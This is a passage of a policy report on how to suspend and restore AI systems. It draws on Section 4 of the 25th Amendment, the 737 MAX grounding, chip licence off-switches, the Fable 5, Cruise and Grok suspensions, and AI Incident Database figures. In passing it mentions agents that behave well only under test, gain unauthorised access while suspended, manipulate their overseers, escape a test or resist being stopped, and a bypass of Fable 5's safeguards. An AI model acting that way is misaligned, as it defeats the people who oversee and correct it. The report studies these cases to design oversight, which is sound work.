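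By law, the FAA can issue an emergency order that takes effect immediately, but it must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency (*Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes*, Federal Register, 2020). The order for these aircraft set no date for their return. The agency repeatedly promised "a thorough process, not a prescribed timeline" (statements collected in FAA, 2021).

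If the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX had expired after 27 days, as a disputed suspension under Section 4 can, airlines could have flown the aircraft again on 9 April 2019. On 1 April, the FAA was still waiting for Boeing's final software. In June, the FAA announced that it had found another potential risk, and Boeing didn't submit its final design documents until October 2020.

Boeing wanted the aircraft back sooner. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing CEO chastised by FAA chief* (2019) reports that in December 2019 the FAA complained that the company's forecasts were too optimistic and were meant to pressure the agency. FAA head Stephen Dickson told Boeing that certification had to be "100% complete" first, according to Central Florida Public Media's *FAA chief pushes back on Boeing pressure* (2019). Because the order had no end date, Boeing could not get its aircraft back by waiting. Each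 month of delay cost it money, so it had a reason to finish the repair.

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) sets out the steps. Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight control computers at once, and engineers tested how it behaved when parts failed. Crews from four airlines took part in pilot workload tests. FAA and Boeing pilots then flew three days of certification flights in summer 2020, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the new training. Dickson took the training and flew the aircraft for two hours. His flight could reveal little about a rare fault, but it tied his reputation to the decision.

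The FAA had approved the original design, so it had an interest in finding that the design needed only a small change. It therefore asked a board of experts who had played no part in that approval to review the repair. Dickson also told Congress that the agency was not delegating any approvals for the flight control system to Boeing (*Statement of Stephen M. Dickson*).

The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but the aircraft could not fly immediately. Airlines first had to make the required changes to each one and get their training programmes approved, and the FAA inspected each new aircraft built during the grounding. In April 2021 Boeing recommended that airlines temporarily withdraw some of the aircraft again because of a manufacturing problem with a backup power unit.

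The FAA lifted the order while Ethiopia's inquiry into the second crash was still open. Perez finds the same approach in the 2013 grounding of the Boeing 787, when each aircraft could fly again once its operator had modified the battery. The test in both cases was whether someone had removed the risk. Likewise, if an agent had obeyed a fraudster's email, a hospital could restore the agent without knowing who sent the email, provided that such an email would no longer work.

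Twenty months was tolerable because airlines could use other aircraft. The hospital can use staff and an older model, but at greater cost each week. A suspension that long would not be tolerable for a system with no substitute. An order without an end date also puts no pressure on the regulator to finish. If the hospital's officers could issue such an order, they might put off testing the agent indefinitely.

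### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building a similar default into the processors that run AI models, by putting thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Each circuit holds an allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence adds to the allowance, and every authorised operation subtracts from it. When the allowance is zero, the circuit blocks a function the chip needs. To get a new licence, the circuit generates a random number and the licensing authority signs a licence for that number alone, so nobody can reuse an old one.

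Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. A chip that needs regular permission stops if the permission doesn't arrive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give a national regulator or treaty body the power to issue these licences, as a "pause button" for chips already in use. In the version that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, a chip whose licence expires could continue at reduced capacity instead of stopping completely.

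The main danger is that legitimate work stops because a message fails to arrive. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore a broken connection, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests that each chip store several licences in advance. But a longer licence also delays a deliberate stop. If the hospital's agent depended on a three-day licence and the officers only declined to renew it, the agent could spend another 6 million dollars before it expired.

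Petrie would also require several independent parties to sign licences jointly, so that a thief with one key could not unlock the chips. If an agent needs three of five signatures to keep running, an absent member makes a stop more likely, whereas an absence makes suspension less likely when suspending the agent takes three of five votes.

These chips don't yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists enforcement built into hardware among the least mature ways to govern AI. Ansari expects development to take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips are in use. A chip licence would also be a crude tool for the hospital, because the provider's processors serve other customers. The hospital can get much of the benefit from credentials that expire unless it renews them.

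In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) apply renewable licences to a single deployed agent. In each period, the people it affects spend credits for or against letting it run. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. Five supporters who spend 4 credits each score (5 × 2)², or 100. One objector who spends 36 scores 36, so the supporters lead by 64 despite spending only 20 credits in total.

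If the lead is large enough, the agent receives a licence for a limited amount of computing. A stopped agent needs a larger lead to start than a running agent needs to continue. For example, if the thresholds were 50 to start and 20 to continue, a lead of 30 would keep a running agent on but not restart a stopped one. This is nearly the reverse of Section 4, which returns power to a suspended president unless two-thirds of both houses object.

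Under this scheme, an agent outside independently certified limits gets no licence, however many people support it. The hospital would need the same rule, because surgeons could vote to bring the agent back without knowing whether it had stopped paying invoices twice. Chandra and colleagues don't intend the scheme for irreversible harm, and they leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it.

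### Short suspensions with conditions for return

The hospital could use short suspensions that lapse unless the officers renew them, as a compromise between restoring the system's authority by default and suspending it indefinitely. This design and the timetable that follows are this report's own proposals.

Each suspension lasts seven days. To renew it, three of the five members of the declaring body must vote again and produce fresh evidence. A new test that reproduces the fault would qualify, as would bank records that nobody had examined before, but a reworded version of the original complaint would not. If the provider has withheld logs that the officers asked for, the refusal counts as fresh evidence, so the provider gains nothing by stalling.

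Officials can get around such a limit by issuing the same order again. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, so the government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. As Perez recounts, an appeals court held that the second order did not violate the injunction, which covered only the first. Someone other than the hospital's officers should therefore judge whether their evidence is fresh.

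A body of three could make this decision and also rule on challenges. The board might appoint one of its own members who had no part in buying the agent, a pharmacist from another hospital, and an engineer who works for neither the hospital nor the provider. Two votes would settle any question. A higher threshold for continuing the suspension would make sense only if the agent, like a president, had a mandate that needed protection. Each member needs a deputy, because a vote with only two people present could be tied.

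When the deciding body upholds a suspension, it should write down what the agent must do to regain its authority, in terms that can be checked. For example, the hospital could require the agent to pay 1,500 test invoices without a duplicate. A condition like "the hospital regains confidence in the agent" is too vague, because nobody can tell when the agent has met it.

If the officers don't renew the suspension in time, or the deciding body doesn't rule, what happens next should depend on why the agent was suspended. After an ordinary fault in a known task, the agent would regain only limited authority, so a mistaken restoration would do little damage. If the officers suspected that the agent was misaligned or controlled by a fraudster, the missed deadline would instead trigger an independent test, which the hospital would have to complete within ten days. The agent would stay off until it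 passed.

### Four stages of return

According to Perez, AI governance has no counterpart to the sequence of repairs and checks that returned the 737 MAX to service. Anthropic did, however, bring Fable 5 back in stages, ending on 1 July 2026. Four stages would be enough for the hospital.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it takes to move on | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Nothing | A written account of the likely cause and the change that removes it | The provider for the model, the hospital's engineers for the agent's memory and settings |
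| Independent test | Place practice orders in a closed copy of the purchasing system | The old version repeats the fault and the repaired version does not | An outside evaluator that neither built nor chose the agent |
| Limited authority | Spend up to 100,000 dollars a day with existing suppliers, but not on critical medicines | Two weeks within every limit, according to bank and stock records | The heads of finance and pharmacy |
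| Full authority | Everything it did before | Monthly checks on a random sample of orders | The deciding body |

The provider certifies the repair because it knows the model best, but it certifies nothing else because it also wants the sale. The outside evaluator should first run the test on the preserved old version. If that version passes, the test cannot detect the fault, so a pass by the repaired version would not show that the fault is fixed.

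The test also has to be long enough. An agent that pays 3% of invoices twice would process 100 invoices without a duplicate about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Lower duplicate rates take longer tests to detect. Suppose the hospital's limit is 20 duplicates in 10,000 invoices, or 0.2%. An agent at exactly that rate would have a 5% chance of processing about 1,500 invoices without a duplicate, so a test of that length with no duplicates is reasonable evidence that the true rate is lower.

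A sound agent could fail this test by bad luck. If it normally duplicates two or three payments in 10,000, it has about a 31% chance of duplicating at least one in 1,500. One duplicate should therefore lead to a longer test, and several should lead to the agent's repair.

Limited authority is necessary because a closed test can't reproduce everything suppliers do. It can also help catch an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Such an agent might still behave well for two weeks under limited authority, so the monthly checks should continue after it regains full authority.

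### A timeline for the hospital

Suppose the agent's 300 duplicate payments all went to one distributor. The officers can't rule out fraud, so they suspend all the agent's authority on a Tuesday. The head of purchasing objects on Wednesday, which is day 0 in the table. The Section 4 column shows the slowest possible dispute, with Congress out of session.

| Day | Hospital | Section 4 |
|---|---|---|
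| 0 | The head of purchasing denies that the agent is at fault. It stays suspended. | The president denies any inability. The vice president keeps the powers. |
| 2 | The officers answer with bank records and stock counts. | The vice president and principal officers have two more days to answer. |
| 4 | The auditor finishes checking both sides' claims. | The second declaration reaches Congress on the last permitted day. |
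| 6 | The deciding body upholds the suspension and sets conditions for return. The officers renew it for seven days. | Congress assembles, and its 21 days begin. |
| 9 | The provider finds that a model update misread the distributor's new invoices, and repairs it. | Congress is still considering the question. |
| 13 | The repaired version passes the independent test. The agent regains limited authority. | Congress is still considering the question. |
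| 27 | After two weeks without a fault, the agent regains full authority. | The time runs out. Without two-thirds of both houses, the president regains every power. |

The hospital reaches its first ruling three weeks before Congress has to, which is reasonable because it needs to persuade three people rather than two houses. Its later dates depend on results. If the repaired version had failed on day 13, the officers could have renewed the suspension for another week, using the failure as new evidence. Congress can't return half of a president's powers, or order another test and vote again after the deadline.

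If patients run short of supplies in the meantime, the hospital should improve the substitute and keep to the timetable, because an urgent need for gloves is not evidence that the agent can pay for them correctly.

### When suspension should become removal

A president's suspension ends at the latest when the presidential term does. The hospital's agent has no term, so after the fourth renewal, about five weeks after the first suspension, the board should have to either adopt a repair plan with a completion date or retire the agent.

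Sometimes the board should decide sooner. If the agent fails the independent test after two attempted repairs, the provider probably doesn't understand the fault. If the agent used the suspension to gain access nobody had given it, the hospital can no longer rely on withdrawing credentials to contain it. Misalignment is harder to judge, because an agent can pass a test while keeping its old aim. The provider should have to show what it changed in training and why that would alter the aim. If the provider can offer only a better test score, the hospital should replace the agent.

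The hospital may also retire an agent that works properly if it finds, after a month, that an older model and two clerks do the work for less money. A president can't lose office because the vice president turned out to be better at the job, but an agent has no claim to its position, so the board can end the contract without finding the agent incapable.

The board should make this decision by a simple majority after hearing from the officers, the provider and the head of purchasing. If the officers who suspended the agent could also retire it, they could avoid having to prove the suspension was justified.

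If the hospital retires the agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials permanently and give its work to a replacement. It should keep the agent's memory and logs, and ask the provider to keep the weights, until any investigation or lawsuit has ended. If the cause turns out to be in the weights, the provider's other customers have the same problem and will need that evidence to decide whether to suspend their own agents.

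## Compare the procedure with real suspensions

Nobody has invoked Section 4, but governments and companies have suspended AI systems. In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline. California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads in October 2023, and in July 2025 the AI company xAI stopped its chatbot, Grok, from posting text. The questions that Section 4 raises apply to each case: who declared the suspension, on what evidence, how many people had to agree, and what ended it.

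### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests.

Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

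On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. The models stayed online after the deadline. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. The legal order took effect immediately, so the 90-minute deadline applied only to the earlier telephone demand.

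The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving a foreign national access to it inside the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

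#### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In conversation, officials told Anthropic about the method of bypassing the safeguards. Nolan (2026) cites reports that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that Anthropic failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

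The last two complaints concern the company's behavior more than the model's capabilities. The two sides had also clashed earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. An outsider can't tell how much each of these reasons mattered. The letter didn't specify the security concern, so Anthropic had to work out from conversations what it was supposed to fix.

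The officials say in their defence that they tried a voluntary approach first. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites Politico's report that the officials saw export controls as a last resort after hours of begging. This resembles the relation between Sections 3 and 4, in which others take a president's powers only if the president won't hand them over.

#### Anthropic's objections

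Anthropic obeyed the order and disputed the evidence for it on the same evening. It said the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that if such a narrow bypass justified recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every leading company.

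Anthropic's later tests supported its position. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

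The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that this bypass added little to what an attacker could already do. But the company had a large financial interest in that conclusion, and its tests covered only the examples in Amazon's report. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published a specific finding, so outsiders cannot compare its evaluation with Anthropic's.

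Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz is scathing about the order and denies that there was any real bypass. But he thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down, and that the White House needs the power to demand this in an emergency, provided someone examines its reasons afterwards.

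Section 4 follows the same sequence but sets deadlines. Under its rules, Anthropic's denial on 12 June would have given the officials until 16 June to renew their declaration or drop it. If they had renewed it, a separate body would have decided between them and the company. IAPP reports that Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the denial had not triggered any deadline for the talks.

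#### One signature and a borrowed power

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. Kessler said that no such review took place here and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Several senior officials, including the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director, took part in the calls to Anthropic, but the order didn't need their consent.

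The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. It also relied on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems. First, the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but it barred nationals of every foreign country. Second, the rules cover the release of a technology to a foreigner, but someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code.

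The government's best reply is that access to a model can leak the technology, because a foreign company can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. According to the essay, this probably would not persuade a court, because the same rules exempt compiled programs from this kind of control, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the original code from them. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

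Section 4 avoids this kind of dispute because the Constitution expressly creates the power. An official who uses a power designed for something else may achieve the same immediate effect, but whoever receives the order has to decide within hours whether it is lawful. A hospital that wants its bank to refuse an agent's payments when three officers tell it to should put that in its contract with the bank in advance.

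#### How the suspension ended

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide it to named organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. The order makes sense because the government could list the users of Mythos 5 but not those of Fable 5.

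Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier closed a small gap, and it may have helped partly by giving the government something definite to approve. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

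The company had kept the models intact, so it could restore them quickly. It also required 30 days' retention of customers' data on Fable 5, so records from the day of release still existed when the suspension ended. If the hospital's purchasing agent had run on Fable 5, it would have lost its model at about ten on a Friday night, though an older Claude model could have taken over some of its work.

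Anthropic noted afterwards that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a bypass on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily someone could find the technique. Such a standard would have helped in June, because the two sides could have argued about the score instead of the company's attitude. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first point.

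The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about bypasses. The June executive order makes such cooperation voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. A person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

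### Cruise's driverless permits

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

According to the order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023), Cruise met officials the following day, showed them video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and did not mention the second movement. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the full video, and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to test cars without a driver and to offer driverless rides.

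The department gave two main reasons for the suspension. A car that moves with a person underneath it may be unable to respond safely to an accident, and a company that omits this from its account prevents the regulator from judging whether its cars are safe. The second reason, which made the omission itself a ground for suspension, is useful for AI agents because an operator that holds the best records could otherwise gain by withholding them.

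The department also had to decide which permits to suspend. The taxi in the accident was operating under the permit for public rides, but the department reasoned that Cruise's driverless test cars might have the same defect, so it suspended both permits. It left in place a third permit for testing cars with a human safety driver, so Cruise could keep working on the defect with someone in the car who could brake.

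California's rules normally require 15 days' notice before a testing permit is suspended. But under the California Code of Regulations, the department "shall immediately suspend" the permit if public safety on the road requires it. Officials must therefore act once they find a danger, but the wording doesn't require them to find it quickly. The department issued its order eleven days after the full video arrived, and driverless taxis kept carrying passengers during that time.

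Cruise could demand a hearing within 60 days, but as under Section 4, contesting the suspension would not lift it. Unlike under Section 4, the department that imposed the suspension would also hear the challenge, through its director or the director's representative. The suspension also had no fixed length. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that the department gave Cruise the steps for reinstatement and would approve reinstatement only when the company had completed them "to the department's satisfaction".

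Cruise never got its driverless permits back. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so the owner's business decision made permanent a suspension that could have ended with a repair. A business decision could also make the suspension of the hospital's agent permanent, which is a reason to make the board choose openly between repairing the agent and retiring it.

### xAI restricts Grok

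Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software that connects Grok to the social network X. The next day, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped it from replying in text. For a time it appeared to answer requests only with images, according to *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*.

No regulator ordered xAI to disable Grok. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, and the update had been live for 16 hours by the time they disabled the bot. It took hours even though xAI owned the system, could read the posts on a public website and needed nobody's permission.

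The engineers tested Grok's instructions piece by piece to find the cause. They blamed outdated lines that had returned with the update, including an instruction to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led to extremist replies to extremist posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company attributed the problem to these instructions and not to the underlying model. Such a diagnosis is possible only if someone has kept the faulty instructions, which are part of an agent's settings and easy to overwrite in a hurry.

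xAI removed the old code, published the new instructions and had Grok posting again within days. Some users objected to the repair and asked for "MechaHitler" back. In one reply, the Grok account called its earlier conduct a bug that "we" had fixed. That is worth very little as evidence, since a chatbot can repeat its owner's explanation whether or not the explanation is correct.

No independent party checked the repair before Grok returned. Six months later xAI restricted Grok again, limiting image generation to paying customers because users had been making sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. By then regulators in several countries were investigating. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who called the new limit a "blunt instrument" that did not address the cause. xAI could decide alone what to switch off, but an outside authority, the European Commission, ordered X to preserve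 all internal documents and data about Grok (Fortune, 2026).

### The three cases side by side

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Cruise, 2023 | Grok, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declared it | The Commerce Secretary | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | xAI, the owner |
| On what evidence | Amazon's report of a bypass, and an unpublished government assessment | Video of the accident, part of which Cruise had left out | Grok's public posts |
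| How many had to agree | One official | One department | Nobody outside the company |
| What survived | Both models and recent customer data | The cars, their software and the permit to test with a safety driver | The underlying model and the faulty instructions |
| Who did the work meanwhile | Anthropic's other models | Other taxi services; safety drivers during tests | Nobody, though Grok still posted images |
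| How anyone contested it | Public statements, meetings with officials, an open letter and an outsider's lawsuit | A right to a hearing inside the department | Complaints from some users |
| What ended it | A new classifier, government tests and negotiation, after 19 days | Nothing; the owner closed the business | The company's own repair, within days |

All three suspensions needed only one organisation's agreement, and the Fable 5 order may be the kind of false alarm that a one-vote rule allows. A second department with its own experts could have asked on 12 June whether older models could do the same thing, a question Anthropic needed only ordinary tests to answer.

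Unlike the vice president and principal officers under Section 4, nobody who ordered these suspensions had to justify them again by a fixed date. The length of each suspension depended mostly on who wanted it to end. xAI judged its own repair and was back within days. Anthropic had to satisfy a government that was under pressure from customers and security experts. Cruise had to satisfy a regulator it had misled, and its owner lost patience first. A deadline for the deciding body would have made the most difference to Anthropic, because its dispute depended on a technical question that an independent panel could have settled in a week.

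In each case, people outside the operator also saw the fault: Amazon's researchers, another government agency and the users of X. This supports the rule that the hospital's officers must meet when a nurse, a supplier or the bank reports possible serious harm.

### What 1,400 incidents reveal

Somebody acted in each of these three cases. Usually nobody does, according to Perez, who studied far more ordinary failures using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses that a nonprofit maintains. The database contained 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them for the other 1,400. Each model read the reports without seeing the other's answers. Perez discarded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

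In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez counts the incident as unstopped.

The system was stopped in the other 241 incidents. Companies and other private bodies decided to stop it in 76, government agencies in 58 and courts in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. A technical cutoff built into the system, which is what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", stopped it in only 32.

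Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. In 340 cases somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632 a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. He found no case in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle.

The totals hide a reversal. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursued an objective over several steps and acted on the world with little human supervision. This definition includes driverless cars.

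| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

For economic harm, the gap was also usually in authority (128 cases, versus 11 in technology). For physical harm, it was usually in technology (51 cases, versus 13 in authority).

#### How far to trust the figures

The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions. Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 60% agreement is still weak support for a finding about feasibility.

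Perez settled the disagreements between the models using rules he had set in advance and his own judgement. He also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed five. The finding that systems are rarely stopped depends little on these decisions. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% had no stop, and resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the overall share with no stop from 80% to about 86%.

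The split between missing authority and missing technology is much less secure. Perez has no agreement rate for it, and the split depends on a rule about deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms. The rule classes all such cases as lacking authority, on the ground that victims mainly need a legal duty to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. But Perez accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content before it appears, so a reader could reasonably class many of these cases as lacking technology.

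He tested the effect on 78 cases that the rule had settled after the models disagreed. In his reported results, authority is the missing element in 80% of the 632 cases. That falls to 77% if the 78 are recoded as cases of a stop that nobody used, and to 68% if they are recoded as missing technology. This test understates the problem, because the models had already applied the rule in their own coding. Both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases where authority was coded as missing. If all 249 counted as missing technology, authority would be the gap in only 257 of the 632 cases, or 41%. If they were left out, it would be the gap in 67% of the remaining cases. Authority is therefore probably the more common gap, but a single coding choice about deepfakes can reverse the result.

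The rule also classified some cases strangely. It placed Grok's posts on X among the cases where authority was missing, although xAI had all the authority it needed and used it. Yet it counted Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, after similar posts, as a stop.

The database has limits. It contains only incidents that somebody reported, and a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, and the collection ends before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test in July 2026. Only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, and both systems were far less capable than today's agents. In 2022, a Cruise taxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. In May 2025, Grok kept inserting an unrelated political subject into its answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

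### What this means for agents

A procedure modelled on Section 4 establishes who has the authority to suspend a system, on what grounds and for how long. On Perez's figures, missing authority accounts for just over half of the incidents that nobody stopped. Agentic systems more often lacked a working means of stopping them, and a fully signed declaration would have made no difference in those 30 cases.

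However, the figure of 30 is a poor guide to an agent that buys medical supplies. Fifteen of the 30 cases involved vehicles and eight involved robots, where the missing technology was often something like a sensor that recognises a person in time. Only six involved software agents. Excluding the agentic cases that caused physical harm leaves 11, of which eight lacked technology and three lacked authority. These 11 are the closest matches to the hospital's agent, but they are too few to support a firm conclusion.

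The figures also imply that in 47 of the 120 agentic incidents somebody could have stopped the system and didn't, though Perez doesn't emphasise this. Thirty-eight of the incidents ended in a stop, a higher rate than for other systems. Of the remaining 82, technology was missing in 30 and authority in five, which leaves the 47. A better procedure might have helped in some of these, because officers who must meet and record a yes or a no can't simply put the decision off. It would have been useless in many others, because two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, and a committee has no time to vote when, for example, a car is about to hit someone.

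The hospital can find out which of these gaps it has by holding an unannounced drill. The officers receive a realistic report of a fault, and an observer times how long they take to sign a declaration and how long the bank then takes to refuse a test payment. The officers need better rules if they argue for a day about who is allowed to sign, and they need engineers to make the declaration block payments if they sign within ten minutes but the test payment still goes through.
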